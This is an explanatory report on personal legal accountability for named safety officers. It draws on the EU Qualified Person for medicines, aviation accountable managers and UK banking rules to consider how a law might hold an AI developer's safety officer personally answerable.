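# Personal legal accountability for named safety officers: lessons from medicines, aviation and banking for AI

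## What does it mean to make a named person legally answerable for safety?

A personal accountability regime is a set of rules that places a legal duty, and a possible sanction, on a named individual as well as on the company. Lawmakers have built such regimes in industries where a failure inside one company can hurt many people outside it. The European Union has had one for medicines since 1975, aviation authorities have one for the organisations they oversee, and the United Kingdom has had its present one for banks since 2016. A law could similarly place a personal duty on an AI safety officer, the person an AI developer names to judge whether a model may be trained, released or kept in use. Such a duty might give the officer more influence inside the company, or it might only give the company someone to blame.

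### One failure, two penalties

In April 2018 TSB, a British retail bank, moved its customers' data onto a new IT platform. The data arrived intact, but the platform immediately began to fail, disrupting branch, telephone, online and mobile banking. The failures affected every branch and a large share of TSB's 5.2 million customers. The bank did not return to normal until December and paid £32.7 million in redress. In December 2022 the Bank of England announced that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms conduct business, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees the soundness of banks, had fined TSB a combined £48.65 million.

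The PRA then fined one individual, Carlos Abarca, who had been TSB's chief information officer. His penalty was £81,620, according to the Bank of England, reduced from £116,600 because he settled. This was about a six-hundredth of TSB's fine. His failing was narrower than the bank's, which was running the migration badly. He had assured the board that the main supplier was ready without making sure that TSB had obtained enough evidence of this from the supplier. The PRA also found that he had not kept the supplier's ability and capacity under review. It announced no finding of dishonesty.

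### Company liability and personal liability

The U.S. Supreme Court and the FCA have both given reasons for holding individuals liable rather than only their company. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court repeated two reasons from *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a case against a drug wholesaler and its president. A corporation can act only through people, and Congress did not want managers to treat penalties as a licence fee for illegitimate business. The jury in *Dotterweich* could not agree on a verdict for the company and convicted only the president. In *Senior management responsibility*, the FCA bases its policy on deterrence, which it believes works best when managers realise the consequences of their actions. That belief about how managers behave needs to be supported by evidence.

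The FCA may also punish an individual but not the firm, for instance if the firm can show that it took all reasonable steps to prevent the breach. More often the individual's liability depends on the company's. Section 37 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 is typical. According to *Proceedings against director, manager, secretary or other similar officer*, by the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, a prosecutor must prove that the company committed an offence and that the officer consented to it, connived at it or caused it by neglect. The British Safety Council's *Directors in the dock* gives the example of a nursery manager whose job included overseeing health and safety. After a toddler's death at the nursery, a court convicted her and fined her £2,000 in October 2022.

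Under Section 37 and the American cases, a court decides after the harm who in the company was close enough to its cause. In 1943 the justices thought it "too treacherous" to define in advance which employees that might be, and left the matter to prosecutors, judges and juries. Deciding this is difficult in a large firm. The law firm CMS notes in *Investigations and enforcement* that personal responsibility is easier to establish where the firm is small or somebody was dishonest. A personal accountability regime avoids much of the difficulty because the company or the regulator designates the person beforehand, and that person accepts the post knowing what it entails. Anyone designated this way is a named officer, whatever title the industry uses.

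### Kinds of sanction

British financial regulators have the fullest range of penalties short of prison. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, a regulator that finds a person guilty of misconduct may impose any fine it considers appropriate and may publish a statement of the misconduct. It can also act on the person's approval, the permission a senior manager needs before taking up the post. It can suspend the approval for up to two years, attach conditions to it or set an end date, and can combine any of these with a fine. The regulator can go further and issue a prohibition order, which bans the person from some or all work in the industry. Anyone who takes on work in breach of the order commits a criminal offence under the Act.

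Criminal penalties can include imprisonment. For British health and safety offences, the HSE's *Legal responsibilities of employers* lists fines, imprisonment and disqualification. At the time of *Park*, a first offence under the American food and drug statute carried up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine, while a repeat offence, or one with intent to defraud or mislead, carried up to three years and $10,000. The fines that courts impose can be trivial. Park, the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, received a criminal conviction and a fine of $50 on each of five counts.

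An employer can reimburse an officer's fine unless a rule forbids it, and a rich officer may barely notice a fine. But the officer must serve a suspension, ban or prison term personally.

### Standards of fault

A named officer's legal risk depends at least as much on what the accuser must prove as on the maximum penalty. The standards below are listed from harshest to mildest for the accused.

| Standard | What the prosecutor or regulator must prove | What the accused must prove |
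|---|---|---|
| Absolute liability | The accused committed the prohibited act | Nothing would help; care is no defence |
| Strict liability with a defence of due care | The accused committed the prohibited act | That they took all reasonable care, on the balance of probabilities |
| Negligence | The act or breach, and the accused's neglect of something their post required | Nothing, in the ordinary case |
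| Failure to take reasonable steps | The company's breach, the accused's responsibility for that activity, and their failure to do what a competent person in the post would have done | Nothing |
| Knowing wrongdoing | The act or breach, and the accused's knowledge of it or intention to bring it about | Nothing |

The split between the top two rows comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978). Many lawyers call both "strict liability", which causes confusion. The city had hired a contractor to dispose of its refuse, and the contractor piled it beside a creek, causing pollution. A court convicted the contractor, and the question was whether the city was guilty too. The city's position resembles that of any officer who answers for work done by others.

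Justice Dickson, writing for the Court, chose the second row as the normal rule for public welfare offences. He considered two arguments for punishing people without fault. People may take more precautions if they know that no excuse will save them, and courts would be swamped by minor cases if each defendant's state of mind had to be proved. He replied that someone who already takes every reasonable precaution has no reason to take more if care is no defence. He knew of no evidence that absolute liability raised standards, and he thought that convicting blameless people might breed contempt for the law. He added that even when the fine is small, the accused loses time, pays lawyers and bears the disgrace of a conviction. The Court ordered a new trial at which the city could try to show that it had taken due care. Britain similarly reverses the burden of proof where a safety duty extends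 only to what is "reasonably practicable". The accused must then prove that nothing more was practicable, as the HSE's *Proceeding against directors, etc* explains.

*Park* is harder to classify. Federal inspectors found signs of rodents in the chain's Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and wrote to Park about it. They found the same in Baltimore in late 1971, and in March 1972 they found some improvement there but still contaminated food. The company pleaded guilty. Park said that he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates, but the jury convicted him. Six of the nine justices upheld the verdict, holding that the prosecution did not need to show that he knew of any wrongdoing, only that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he had failed to do so. An officer could still claim to have been "powerless", but he had to bring some evidence of it, and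 the government then had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did have the power. In a footnote, the Court answered the objection that no president can supervise 874 shops by pointing out that he could have kept 16 warehouses clean.

Lawyers usually classify the case as strict liability. Justice Stewart, dissenting with two others, said that the majority's test was really "the language of negligence", and he agreed with that test. He has a point, because a test that depends on having power and failing to use it already contains a good deal of fault. He objected to the trial judge's instructions, which relied on the word "responsible" and left the jurors to decide what it meant.

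An officer who did not know about a safety failing can still be liable for negligence if they should have known. R v P Ltd, a 2007 ruling on section 37, depended on whether the circumstances should have prompted the officer to enquire and whether the missing precaution fell within the functions of the office (New Law Journal, *Health and Safety*, 2007). The HSE notes that directors cannot protect themselves by arranging the business so that bad news never reaches them.

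Failure to take reasonable steps is similar to negligence, and the main difference is that it is defined more precisely. Under the FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017), the regulator compares the individual with a competent manager at that time, in the same position, with the same role and responsibilities. The regulator must prove every element, and sometimes it fails. A tribunal dismissed the case that the FCA's predecessor brought under earlier rules against John Pottage, a manager at the bank UBS. It accepted that the firm had failings but, as CMS reports, found that Pottage himself had taken reasonable steps.

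Knowing wrongdoing is the mildest standard for the accused because it is the hardest to prove. Under the British statute's part on *Performance of Regulated Activities* (2017), a person can be liable for being "knowingly concerned" in the firm's breach, a condition separate from the reasonable-steps test. Someone who merely failed to ask questions is not liable under a knowledge standard, though Canadian criminal law treats wilful blindness as knowledge. This standard gives safety officers a perverse incentive to read less, whereas negligence and reasonable-steps standards encourage them to stay informed.

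### When the officer is a scapegoat

A scapegoat, in the useful sense, is a person punished for a failure that they lacked the power, information or resources to prevent. An officer who could have prevented the failure is not a scapegoat in this sense, even if they take the blame alone while guiltier colleagues go free. By the PRA's findings, Abarca was not a scapegoat, because he ran the relationship with the supplier and could have asked for better evidence before he reassured the board. But he settled, so those findings are the regulator's own account.

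Under absolute liability, a court can make an officer a scapegoat while applying the law correctly. The other standards give officers some protection, but unevenly. The *Park* defence explicitly addresses an officer's power, but it is less clear how far it would protect one who asked for money to fix the warehouse and did not get it. Much therefore depends on what authority the named officer had.

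### Whom a law can name

Lawmakers can name the person who certifies, the person who controls the money, or the heads of separate functions.

Under the EU medicines regime, no batch can go on sale until a named Qualified Person certifies it. *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations* (Renger and Schmidt, 2010) explains that this person is personally responsible alongside the company. Aviation regimes name an accountable manager, who has the authority to fund and carry out everything the safety rules require. The UK financial regime names senior managers who head separate functions, and each has a Statement of Responsibilities that sets out what they are answerable for. The FCA (2026) trimmed this regime in April but kept the principle of senior accountability.

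Each choice has a weakness. A certifier is a gatekeeper, a person whose consent is legally required before an activity can go ahead. Certifiers can stop a product but may have no budget to fix the process behind it. The person who controls the budget often depends on others to identify what needs fixing. Heads of functions know their own areas, but when a failure falls between two areas, each head can blame the other. British banks must therefore also give their regulators a map of how responsibilities are divided among managers.

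### Five questions for any regime

1. What must the person do? Signing a certificate happens at a definite moment and leaves a record. Overseeing a business goes on every day, and it is far easier to argue afterwards about whether somebody did it well.
2. What can they stop or fund? Formal authority in a job description may differ from what the chief executive would tolerate.
3. What are they able to know? Abarca depended on a supplier and Park on his subordinates. An officer who judges a complicated product will nearly always depend on somebody else's tests.
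4. What protects them when they refuse? A refusal costs the employer money immediately, while the harm it prevents is invisible, so the officer needs some defence against dismissal or quieter forms of pressure.
5. What must an accuser prove before anyone can punish them? The time allowed matters here as well as the standard of fault. British financial regulators now have six years from the day they learn of misconduct to begin proceedings, so an officer may have to explain a decision long after leaving the company, from whatever records still exist.

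## How does the Qualified Person control the release of a medicine in the EU?

Factories make medicine in batches, and one bad batch can hurt patients even when the medicine itself is sound. EU law therefore requires the Qualified Person, a trained scientist, to decide separately whether to release each batch.

### Who can hold the post

The European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, created the post of Qualified Person in Directive 75/319/EEC of 1975. The rules are now in Articles 48 to 52 of *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), which combined the Community's medicines laws into one text. Article 50 still allows people who were already doing the work when the 1975 directive took effect to continue without the degree that newcomers need.

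To hold a manufacturing authorisation, the licence to make medicines, a company must have suitable premises, technical equipment, control facilities and the services of at least one Qualified Person under Article 41 of the 2001 directive. Article 48 requires that person to be permanently and continuously available. A company that loses its only Qualified Person has nobody who can lawfully release its products.

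The directive does not require the Qualified Person to be independent of the business. A manufacturer who is an individual with the right qualifications may act as their own Qualified Person. Lawmakers relied on scientific training and personal responsibility to keep Qualified Persons honest, and accepted that they might profit from the sale.

Article 49 requires a Qualified Person to have completed a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. A course of three and a half years is enough if a period of theoretical and practical training follows it. The candidate also needs practical experience, normally two years, of testing medicines at an authorised manufacturer.

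Countries apply these conditions differently. *How to become a QP in the EU* explains that the national authority registers each Qualified Person, whose post is tied to a particular European manufacturing authorisation, so they cannot sign for whichever company asks. In Denmark, the medicines authority can waive the requirement to have studied every subject on the directive's list. *Authority uses Margin of Interpretation regarding Qualification as QP* presents this as a possible way for other countries to prevent a shortage of Qualified Persons.

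The United Kingdom kept the role of Qualified Person when it left the EU. The schedule of qualifications for *Regulation 41* (2022) in the UK's Human Medicines Regulations still requires a course of at least four years, but the British licensing authority now decides which courses count as equivalent to a university degree.

### What the signature covers

Under *Article 51*, the Qualified Person is responsible for ensuring that each batch made in the EU complies with national law and the marketing authorisation. This authorisation is the licence for the product, separate from the factory's licence, and specifies, among other things, how the company makes the medicine and what test results the finished product must give. The Qualified Person must also ensure that the packaging of medicines for the EU market carries the safety features that help pharmacists detect fakes.

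The Qualified Person then certifies the batch in a register, which must stay available to the authority's inspectors for at least five years. According to the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the part of the EU manufacturing guide on batch release, each batch's certificate carries the Qualified Person's name, signature and the date. On the certificate, the signatory certifies in the first person that all the manufacturing stages fully complied with the rules.

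Article 51 imposes this responsibility "without prejudice to his relationship with the holder of the manufacturing authorization". This most naturally means that the duty exists alongside the employment contract, so an employer's instruction neither removes the duty nor excuses a false certificate.

Several companies on different continents may have contributed to one packet of tablets, so nobody could personally check everything the certificate covers. Annex 16 therefore separates the tasks the Qualified Person must see to personally from those other people may carry out.

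The Qualified Person must personally ensure three things: that the manufacturing authorisation permits the certification, that the company has met any additional duties in national law, and that the certification is in the register. A lawyer could do most of these legal checks.

The scientific substance is in a longer list of 21 points, which the Qualified Person may delegate to trained staff or outside parties. For example, somebody must establish that:

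- the starting materials came from suitable sources and met their specifications
- auditors have inspected the sites that made and tested the medicine and its active substance
- the manufacturing and testing processes are still in the state in which the company validated them
- the records are complete and the finished product passed its tests
- no current complaint, investigation or recall rules out certifying this batch.

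The Qualified Person can delegate tasks but remains responsible for them. They may rely on the company's quality system but need continuing assurance that this reliance is "well founded". Most of the job is therefore judging whether other people's work can be trusted. If an outside firm audits a supplier, for instance, the Qualified Person should ensure that somebody has assessed and approved the audit report in writing. They should also know of any audit finding with a critical impact on quality before they certify the batches concerned. Carlos Abarca's lapse at TSB was also a failure to judge properly whether others' work could be trusted.

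The company that holds the marketing authorisation keeps ultimate responsibility for the medicine's safety, quality and efficacy over its whole lifetime. The Qualified Person has the narrower duty of ensuring that each batch was made and checked as the rules and the licence require. If every batch of a drug causes a side effect that no trial detected, a Qualified Person who certified correctly made batches has not failed in this duty. This limit matters when applying the regime to AI models, where the doubt is more often about the design than about a faulty copy.

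### One batch, from records to release

Suppose a company makes paracetamol tablets at one site in the EU and a contractor packs them at another. A written agreement between the two companies sets out who does what. The packing site must have its own Qualified Person, who signs a confirmation that the packing complied with the agreement and with good manufacturing practice (the EU's standards for running a medicines factory).

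The Qualified Person who will certify the finished batch receives this confirmation and must also have access to the production records, test results and audit reports. They can take full responsibility for every stage or share it with the Qualified Person at the packing site. If they share it, everyone involved must formally agree a document that defines each person's part, including who assesses the effect of anything that went wrong. The document serves the same purpose as the responsibility maps of British banks.

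Suppose the marketing authorisation requires the tablets to contain between 95% and 105% of the stated dose, and the laboratory reports 93%. The Qualified Person cannot certify the batch on that result. The company has to investigate whether the laboratory made a mistake or the tablets really are too weak. Annex 16 allows certification before every investigation is closed, but only if the work has gone far enough to support the decision.

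If the laboratory shows that an analyst prepared the sample wrongly, and a valid test gives 99%, the Qualified Person can consider certifying the batch, but must first decide whether the explanation is true. Commercial pressure probably does the most damage here, because a laboratory error is the only explanation that lets the company sell the batch, and the people who offer it may sincerely believe it.

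If the tablets really contain 93% of the dose, the batch has failed its specification and the Qualified Person cannot certify it for release, however thorough the risk assessment. Annex 16 allows them to accept an unexpected deviation only where the active substance, the other ingredients, the packaging and the finished product all meet their registered specifications.

The decision is harder when the tablets pass every test but the manufacturing process deviated from the marketing authorisation, for example because a dryer ran above the permitted temperature for twenty minutes. The Qualified Person may certify the batch if the company has thoroughly investigated the deviation and corrected its root cause, and if the risk assessors conclude that the potential effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible. The assessors should consider whether to add the batch to the company's stability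 programme, which tests how the medicine ages. For a biological medicine, they must also bear in mind that departures from the approved process can have unexpected effects. If the company wants to keep running the dryer at the higher temperature, it may have to apply for a change to the marketing authorisation.

The Qualified Person's discretion in these cases depends on what counts as negligible, and two competent scientists could disagree about that after reading the same dryer log. But the assessment is in writing, so an inspector can later see what the Qualified Person knew and what reasons they accepted.

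Until the Qualified Person certifies the batch, it must stay in quarantine at the manufacturing site or travel under quarantine to another site that the authority has approved for this purpose. Separate storage, labels or a validated computer system should keep it out of saleable stock. After certification, the Qualified Person formally and unambiguously notifies the site holding the batch, and the company can then transfer it for sale.

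A batch stays where it is until the Qualified Person signs. This gives them an advantage that many safety officers lack, because they can block a release without having to halt anything, overrule a colleague or persuade the board to change course.

### What the company can do after a refusal

If the Qualified Person refuses to certify a batch, it cannot be sold in the EU or exported, because Annex 16 requires certification for both. The annex contains no appeal procedure and gives the chief executive no power to certify in the Qualified Person's place.

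A company that still thinks the batch should be released can investigate further and present better evidence. It can also leave the batch in quarantine or destroy it. Applying to change the marketing authorisation may help with later batches made the same way.

If a Qualified Person refuses to certify a batch, the company might also ask another one. The directive requires at least one Qualified Person and sets no maximum, and Annex 16 contains no rule against taking a refused batch to a second. This gap is narrow, because only a Qualified Person of the manufacturer or importer described in the marketing authorisation can certify, so the company cannot simply hire an outsider to sign for one batch. The second Qualified Person should also know about and take into account any deviation that could affect compliance, and would sign in their own name.

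Still, the register records certifications, and Annex 16 does not require a matching record of refusals. An inspector reading the register would see the second person's signature but might have to check the investigation file to learn that a colleague had declined to certify the batch.

When a company takes its test samples of an imported medicine at a factory outside the EU, it should notify the supervisory authority of any confirmed result outside specification and investigate it as a potential quality defect. The regulator then learns of the problem whether or not a second Qualified Person would have been willing to sign.

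### What the new EU law changes

Articles 48 to 52 were still in force in late 2026, but the EU had approved their replacement. The European Parliament gave final approval on 25 November 2026 to a reform of pharmaceutical law that includes a new directive and a new regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs*. CursDeGuvernare's *Noi norme europene pentru industria pharma* reported that Parliament and the Council still had to sign both laws and publish them in the EU's Official Journal, and that the laws would enter into force 20 days after publication.

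Sidley's *EU Pharma Package* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes a 24-month transitional period for many of the provisions. The Council of the European Union's compromise text applies that period to the repeal of the 2001 directive, so the old articles will stay in force until at least the end of 2028.

Articles 151 to 154 of that compromise text cover the Qualified Person. A manufacturer must still have one, and that person must still certify every batch in a register. The text explicitly requires the Qualified Person to live and work in the EU. It also moves the qualifications into an annex, which brings no "real relief" according to the trade news item *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*. The manufacturer and the Qualified Person must both ensure that the Qualified Person's experience suits the types of product they certify.

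The larger change concerns decentralised manufacturing, in which small sites, often close to the patient, do some of the making or testing under the control of a central site. The Qualified Person at the central site must supervise this work, audit the small sites regularly and visit them in person periodically. They must also send the national authority an annual inventory of changes at each site and immediately report any change that could affect quality or safety. If a problem at a small site affects the medicine's quality or safety, the Qualified Person and the marketing authorisation holder must both inform the authorities without undue delay.

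These duties turn part of the job from certification into continuous oversight, and the legislators seem to have anticipated the extra work. The Qualified Person's resources must be in proportion to the number and activity of the small sites, and a company that registers a site must prove that its central site has those resources. Articles 48 to 52 of the 2001 directive do not guarantee the Qualified Person such resources.

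### Who punishes a Qualified Person

Article 52 of the directive requires each Member State to ensure that Qualified Persons fulfil their duties, through either administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. A Member State may also provide for a Qualified Person's temporary suspension once administrative or disciplinary proceedings begin, but it does not have to. The directive does not set a fine or a prison term for a Qualified Person who certifies a bad batch.

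Where regulators have the power to suspend a Qualified Person, they can use it when proceedings open, before anyone has established that the person did anything wrong. Under the Council of the European Union text, a suspension will apply to all the manufacturing authorisations concerned, so a person who certifies for several manufacturers could lose all that work at once. A manufacturer with no other Qualified Person would suffer too.

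The same text leaves Member States to set the penalties, which must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and no lighter than those for similar breaches of national law. It lists subjects the national rules must cover, including falsified medicines, active substances, the monitoring of side effects, and advertising. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not include wrongful certification by a Qualified Person.

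The consequences of a false or careless certificate therefore depend on the country. A Qualified Person in Germany answers under German penalty rules and one in Britain under British rules, even though their daily work is nearly the same. The personal risk of holding the post depends on both the national law and how often the authorities use it.

### The five questions answered

1. What must the person do? They must decide about one batch at a time and sign their name to the decision. The standard for it exists before the batch does, and most of it is quite specific, because the marketing authorisation contains the numbers that the test results must meet. Decentralised manufacturing will add duties of supervision.

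2. What can they stop or fund? They can stop any batch, but Articles 48 to 52 give them no budget. A Qualified Person who keeps seeing the same fault can only keep refusing, which may persuade the company to pay for a repair, since each refusal costs it a batch.

3. What are they able to know? They know a great deal about the product's specification but often little at first hand about how the work was done. Imports show the difficulty best. Unless the EU has a suitable arrangement with the exporting country, the medicine must undergo full testing in a Member State, which gives the Qualified Person evidence that doesn't depend on the foreign factory. The samples may still come from that factory, provided that the company has audited the site, shown scientifically that the samples represent the imported batch and made random periodic checks after import. Several finished batches may also come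 from the same bulk product, and the Qualified Persons who certify them may then rely on the tests of the first one if they can justify it. Each of these economies is reasonable, but each adds another person whose honesty the certificate depends on.

4. What protects them when they refuse? The release rules protect the decision well but the person much less. Neither Articles 48 to 52 nor Annex 16 bars a company from dismissing a Qualified Person who refuses too often, so that protection has to come from employment law or a professional body. The company's own need for a Qualified Person helps, and a shortage of them would help more, because a replacement would be hard to find. An individual manufacturer who acts as their own Qualified Person has no employer to fear, but has every commercial reason to sign. None of these rules shows how often Qualified Persons give way, which is a question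 about behaviour and needs evidence from the people who do the job.

5. What must an accuser prove? The directive does not set a standard of fault. Article 51 makes the Qualified Person responsible for "securing" that each batch complies, and a strict reader could take this as a duty to achieve the result, so that any defective batch would be a breach. The Annex 16 test of whether reliance on others was well founded is closer to negligence. The difference matters most when somebody has deceived the Qualified Person, for example with a forged audit report. If the duty is to achieve the result, they have failed. If it is to rely on others only with good reason, they may have done everything that anyone could ask, and to punish them would be to make them a scapegoat.

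## What does an aviation accountable manager answer for?

A medicines manufacturer can hold back a finished batch and test it, but the safety of an airline's daily flights depends on things it paid for months earlier, such as training, spare parts and enough pilots to let tired ones rest. Aviation rules therefore put the personal duty on the accountable manager, who controls the money, and leave most of the daily safety work to others.

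### Authority first, then responsibility

An airline needs an air operator certificate to carry paying passengers. The EU sets the conditions for holding one in Regulation 965/2012, which the United Kingdom kept when it left the EU. Two of the regulation's provisions define the accountable manager's position.

Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's (CAA) *ORO.GEN.210 Personnel requirements*, an operator must appoint an accountable manager with "authority for ensuring that all activities can be financed and carried out" as the rules require. That person is responsible for establishing and maintaining an effective management system. The CAA's *ORO.GEN.200 Management system* requires this system to include a safety policy, a way to identify hazards and manage risks, trained staff, and a compliance function that reports its findings to the accountable manager. It must also include clear lines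 of responsibility, with "a direct safety accountability of the accountable manager".

Before it can fly, an airline must give its accountable manager the power to prevent safety failures. In the *Park* case, the American courts had to decide, after food had been contaminated, whether the supermarket president had had the power to prevent it.

The accountable manager is often the chief executive. Under guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, the accountable manager has overall responsibility for running the organisation. If somebody else holds the post, the regulator should be assured that this person has direct access to the chief executive and the necessary funding for air operations. North Macedonia's Civil Aviation Agency's *OPS CHK 004 Nominated persons qualification review Checklist* (2026), which uses the same guidance, has inspectors check for "sufficient financial autonomy"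 but doesn't define "sufficient". Inspectors can look at the budget on the day of the appointment, but it is much harder to predict how the airline's owners will respond to later requests for more money.

The accountable manager also signs a statement confirming that the operator will continuously follow the rules and its own manuals. This is a promise about everything the operator will do from then on, whereas a Qualified Person's certificate concerns one existing batch, and an inspector can compare it with the test results. It would be hard to show that the manager's statement was false when it was signed, so its main use is probably to stop the manager from claiming later that someone else was responsible for safety.

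### Who does the safety work

Under ORO.GEN.210, the operator must also nominate one or more people, who answer to the accountable manager, to ensure it keeps complying with the rules. In an airline, they head areas such as flight operations, crew training and ground operations. The operations manual should contain their names and duties, according to the UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.135(a) Personnel requirements*.

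The accountable manager should also designate a compliance monitoring manager, who checks that the airline follows the rules. Under EASA's guidance, this person should be independent, with direct access to the accountable manager and to every part of the airline, and should not be one of the other nominated persons. Auditors should not be responsible for whatever they audit.

The safety manager looks for what might go wrong, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. The UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.200(a)(1) Management system* lists the manager's functions as facilitating the analysis of hazards, monitoring whether the airline carries out its safety actions, reporting on performance, keeping the documents, arranging training, giving advice and following up internal investigations. None of these functions gives the manager the power to spend money or stop a flight. The competencies in the UK CAA's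 *GM1 ORO.GEN.200(a)(1) Management system* include "interpersonal, influencing and leadership skills", which a person needs most when they cannot give orders.

Larger operators should have a safety review board, which the accountable manager chairs and the heads of the functional areas sit on. The board monitors safety performance and whether the operator acts in time, and it should ensure that safety work gets appropriate resources. The safety manager "may attend, as appropriate", which is a weak entitlement for the person who knows most about the subject.

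Suppose crew reports show that pilots on one route keep approaching the runway too fast. The safety manager analyses the reports and recommends extra simulator sessions. The head of crew training agrees but has no money left this year. The matter goes to the board, where the accountable manager can pay for the sessions, drop the route or decide that the risk is acceptable. If the accountable manager accepts the risk, the safety manager can record the advice and raise the subject again, but has no veto under the rules. An AI safety officer who could only advise would be in the safety manager's position, even if a law gave them the accountable manager's liability.

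Small operators can combine these posts. EASA normally treats an operator as complex if it has more than 20 full-time staff in the regulated activity. In a non-complex operator, the accountable manager may also monitor compliance. According to the UK CAA's *GM1 ORO.AOC.135(a) Personnel requirements*, one person can even fill every nominated post, with an independent person conducting the audits.

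### How far the regulator approves each person

The EU's binding implementing rules for aviation include the accountable manager but not the safety manager. Below those rules are "acceptable means of compliance", which are standard ways of meeting a rule that an operator may replace with something equally good. EASA's *FAQ n.19140* (2014) explained that appointing a safety manager is only one means of complying. EASA's *FAQ n.19148* (2014) said that nothing in the agency's guidance prevented the safety manager of a complex operator from also being a nominated person. The head of flight operations could therefore be the person assessing the risks of those operations, provided the regulator thought this suited the size and nature of the airline.

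An airline applying for its certificate must give the regulator its accountable manager's name, position, qualifications and experience, and explain how it will ensure that it can finance its activities. It needs the regulator's approval before it changes its accountable manager. The UK CAA's *ARO.GEN.330 Changes — organisations* requires the CAA to suspend, limit or revoke the certificate of an operator that makes such a change without approval.

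Replacing a safety manager does not need prior approval unless the accountable manager also does that job. The operator should inform the UK CAA at least 20 days before a planned change of safety manager or nominated person, according to its *AMC1 ORO.GEN.130 Changes related to an AOC holder*. The CAA has more control over maintenance companies. It should reserve the right to interview nominees for their senior posts before deciding whether to accept them, according to its *AMC1 145.B.330 Changes — organisations*.

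The accountable manager holds no personal licence for the post. The aviation regulator approves the appointment as a change to the organisation, whereas British financial regulators approve the individual and can later suspend that approval.

### The accountable executive in international and American rules

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, calls the equivalent person the accountable executive. Annex 19 to its founding convention, which covers safety management, defines the accountable executive as a single, identifiable person responsible for the effective and efficient performance of the organisation's safety management system. A company therefore cannot spread the responsibility over a committee. Annex 19 also requires the organisation to appoint a safety manager, which makes the international standard firmer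 on this point than the EU's binding rule for airlines.

The American rules, in Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, are more specific about the power an accountable executive must have. The executive must be the final authority over the operations, control the money and staff those operations need, and retain ultimate responsibility for their safety performance. The executive must also sign the safety policy, regularly review safety performance and direct action where it falls short. Part 5 has applied to large airlines since 2015, and the Federal Aviation Administration extended it in 2024 to charter operators and some manufacturers.

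Under Part 5, the accountable executive designates managers who coordinate the safety management system and report back. A separate American rule requires each large airline to have a director of safety and to notify the regulator within ten days if the director changes or the post falls vacant. Europe divides the work in the same way, but its rules differ in how clearly they describe the accountable person's control over resources and how firmly they establish the safety specialist's post.

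### What a regulator can do after a failure

The regulator mostly acts against the organisation's certificate. Under Article 253 of *The Air Navigation Order 2016* (2016), the CAA may provisionally suspend or vary a certificate while it looks into a case, and may revoke it after due inquiry if it finds sufficient ground. Losing the certificate is a far more serious threat than most fines because the airline can no longer fly. EU rules class both the lack of an accountable manager and obtaining a certificate by falsifying documents as level 1 findings, the most serious kind.

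A breach can also be a minor crime in Britain. The Order's *Schedule 13 Penalties* lists ORO.GEN.200 and ORO.GEN.210 among the provisions for which *Part 10 Prohibited behaviour, directives, rules, powers and penalties* sets a maximum fine of level 4 on the standard scale, which is £2,500. The two rules mostly impose duties on the operator, and only the sentence about maintaining an effective management system places one directly on the accountable manager.

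If somebody breaks the rules in relation to an aircraft, the Order also treats the operator and the pilot in command as having broken them, unless they prove that they exercised all due diligence and did not consent to or connive in the breach. This provision does not cover the accountable manager, who sets the training budget, though they can still be liable in other ways.

If an accountable manager faces prison, it will usually be under general criminal law, for manslaughter or a similar offence after people have died.

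### Helios Airways

On 14 August 2005 a Boeing 737 flown by Helios Airways, a Cypriot budget airline, left Larnaca for Prague with a planned stop in Athens. The cabin did not pressurise, and the pilots lost consciousness from lack of oxygen without realising what was wrong. The aircraft flew on under autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed near Grammatiko in Greece, killing all 121 people on board.

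Greece's accident investigation board, AAIASB, reported in 2006 on the crash and on earlier audits of the airline by British inspectors working for the Cypriot authorities. According to the CAA, the accountable manager had received warnings about poor standards and a lack of management control in November 2003, March 2004 and July 2004. After the July audit, the inspector wrote that there was "evidence of flight safety being compromised" and wanted the accountable manager to review the management structure urgently. The manager responsible for training standards had resigned in June, and the post was still vacant in September.

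In May 2004, the inspector who would write the damning July report recommended approval for the aircraft that later crashed, stating that no problems were outstanding. A handwritten note shows that inspectors considered the July findings closed by March 2005, five months before the crash. The accountable manager could have cited both facts in their defence. Cyprus Mail's *SUMMARY of the Greek Air Accident Investigating Committee report* nevertheless lists the operator's deficiencies in organisation, quality management and safety culture among the latent causes, along with inadequate oversight by the regulator.

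Prosecutors in both Cyprus and Greece brought charges, and the courts reached different results.

| Defendant | Cyprus | Greece |
|---|---|---|
| Andreas Drakos, executive chairman | Acquittal in 2011, then a retrial order; prosecution ended in 2013 | Not a defendant |
| Demetris Pantazis, managing director | As for Drakos | Conviction in 2012; appeal failed in 2013 |
| George Kikides, operations manager | As for Drakos | As for Pantazis |
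| Ianko Stoimenov, chief pilot | As for Drakos | As for Pantazis |
| Alan Irwin, chief engineer | Not a defendant | Conviction in 2012; appeal succeeded in 2013 |

In Cyprus the airline was also a defendant. The prosecution had to prove that the pilots were unfit to fly, that their mistakes caused the crash, and that Helios knew or should have known they were unfit. Cyprus Mail's *Helios defendants acquitted* reported that two of the three judges decided there was no case to answer. These two judges found no causal link between the defendants and the alleged negligence. They added that Drakos and Pantazis would have been acquitted even if the prosecution had proved its case, because the operations manager and the chief pilot were responsible for hiring and evaluating pilots.

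The Athens court took the opposite view of the managing director. It found Pantazis, Kikides and Stoimenov guilty of letting the aircraft leave with an unfit crew, according to Greek Reporter. The appeal court upheld their convictions with a nominal sentence of 122 years each. The courts commuted this to ten years and then to a fine, and the men went free after paying about €73,000 each, according to Cyprus Mail's *Helios tragedy marks 21st anniversary* (2026).

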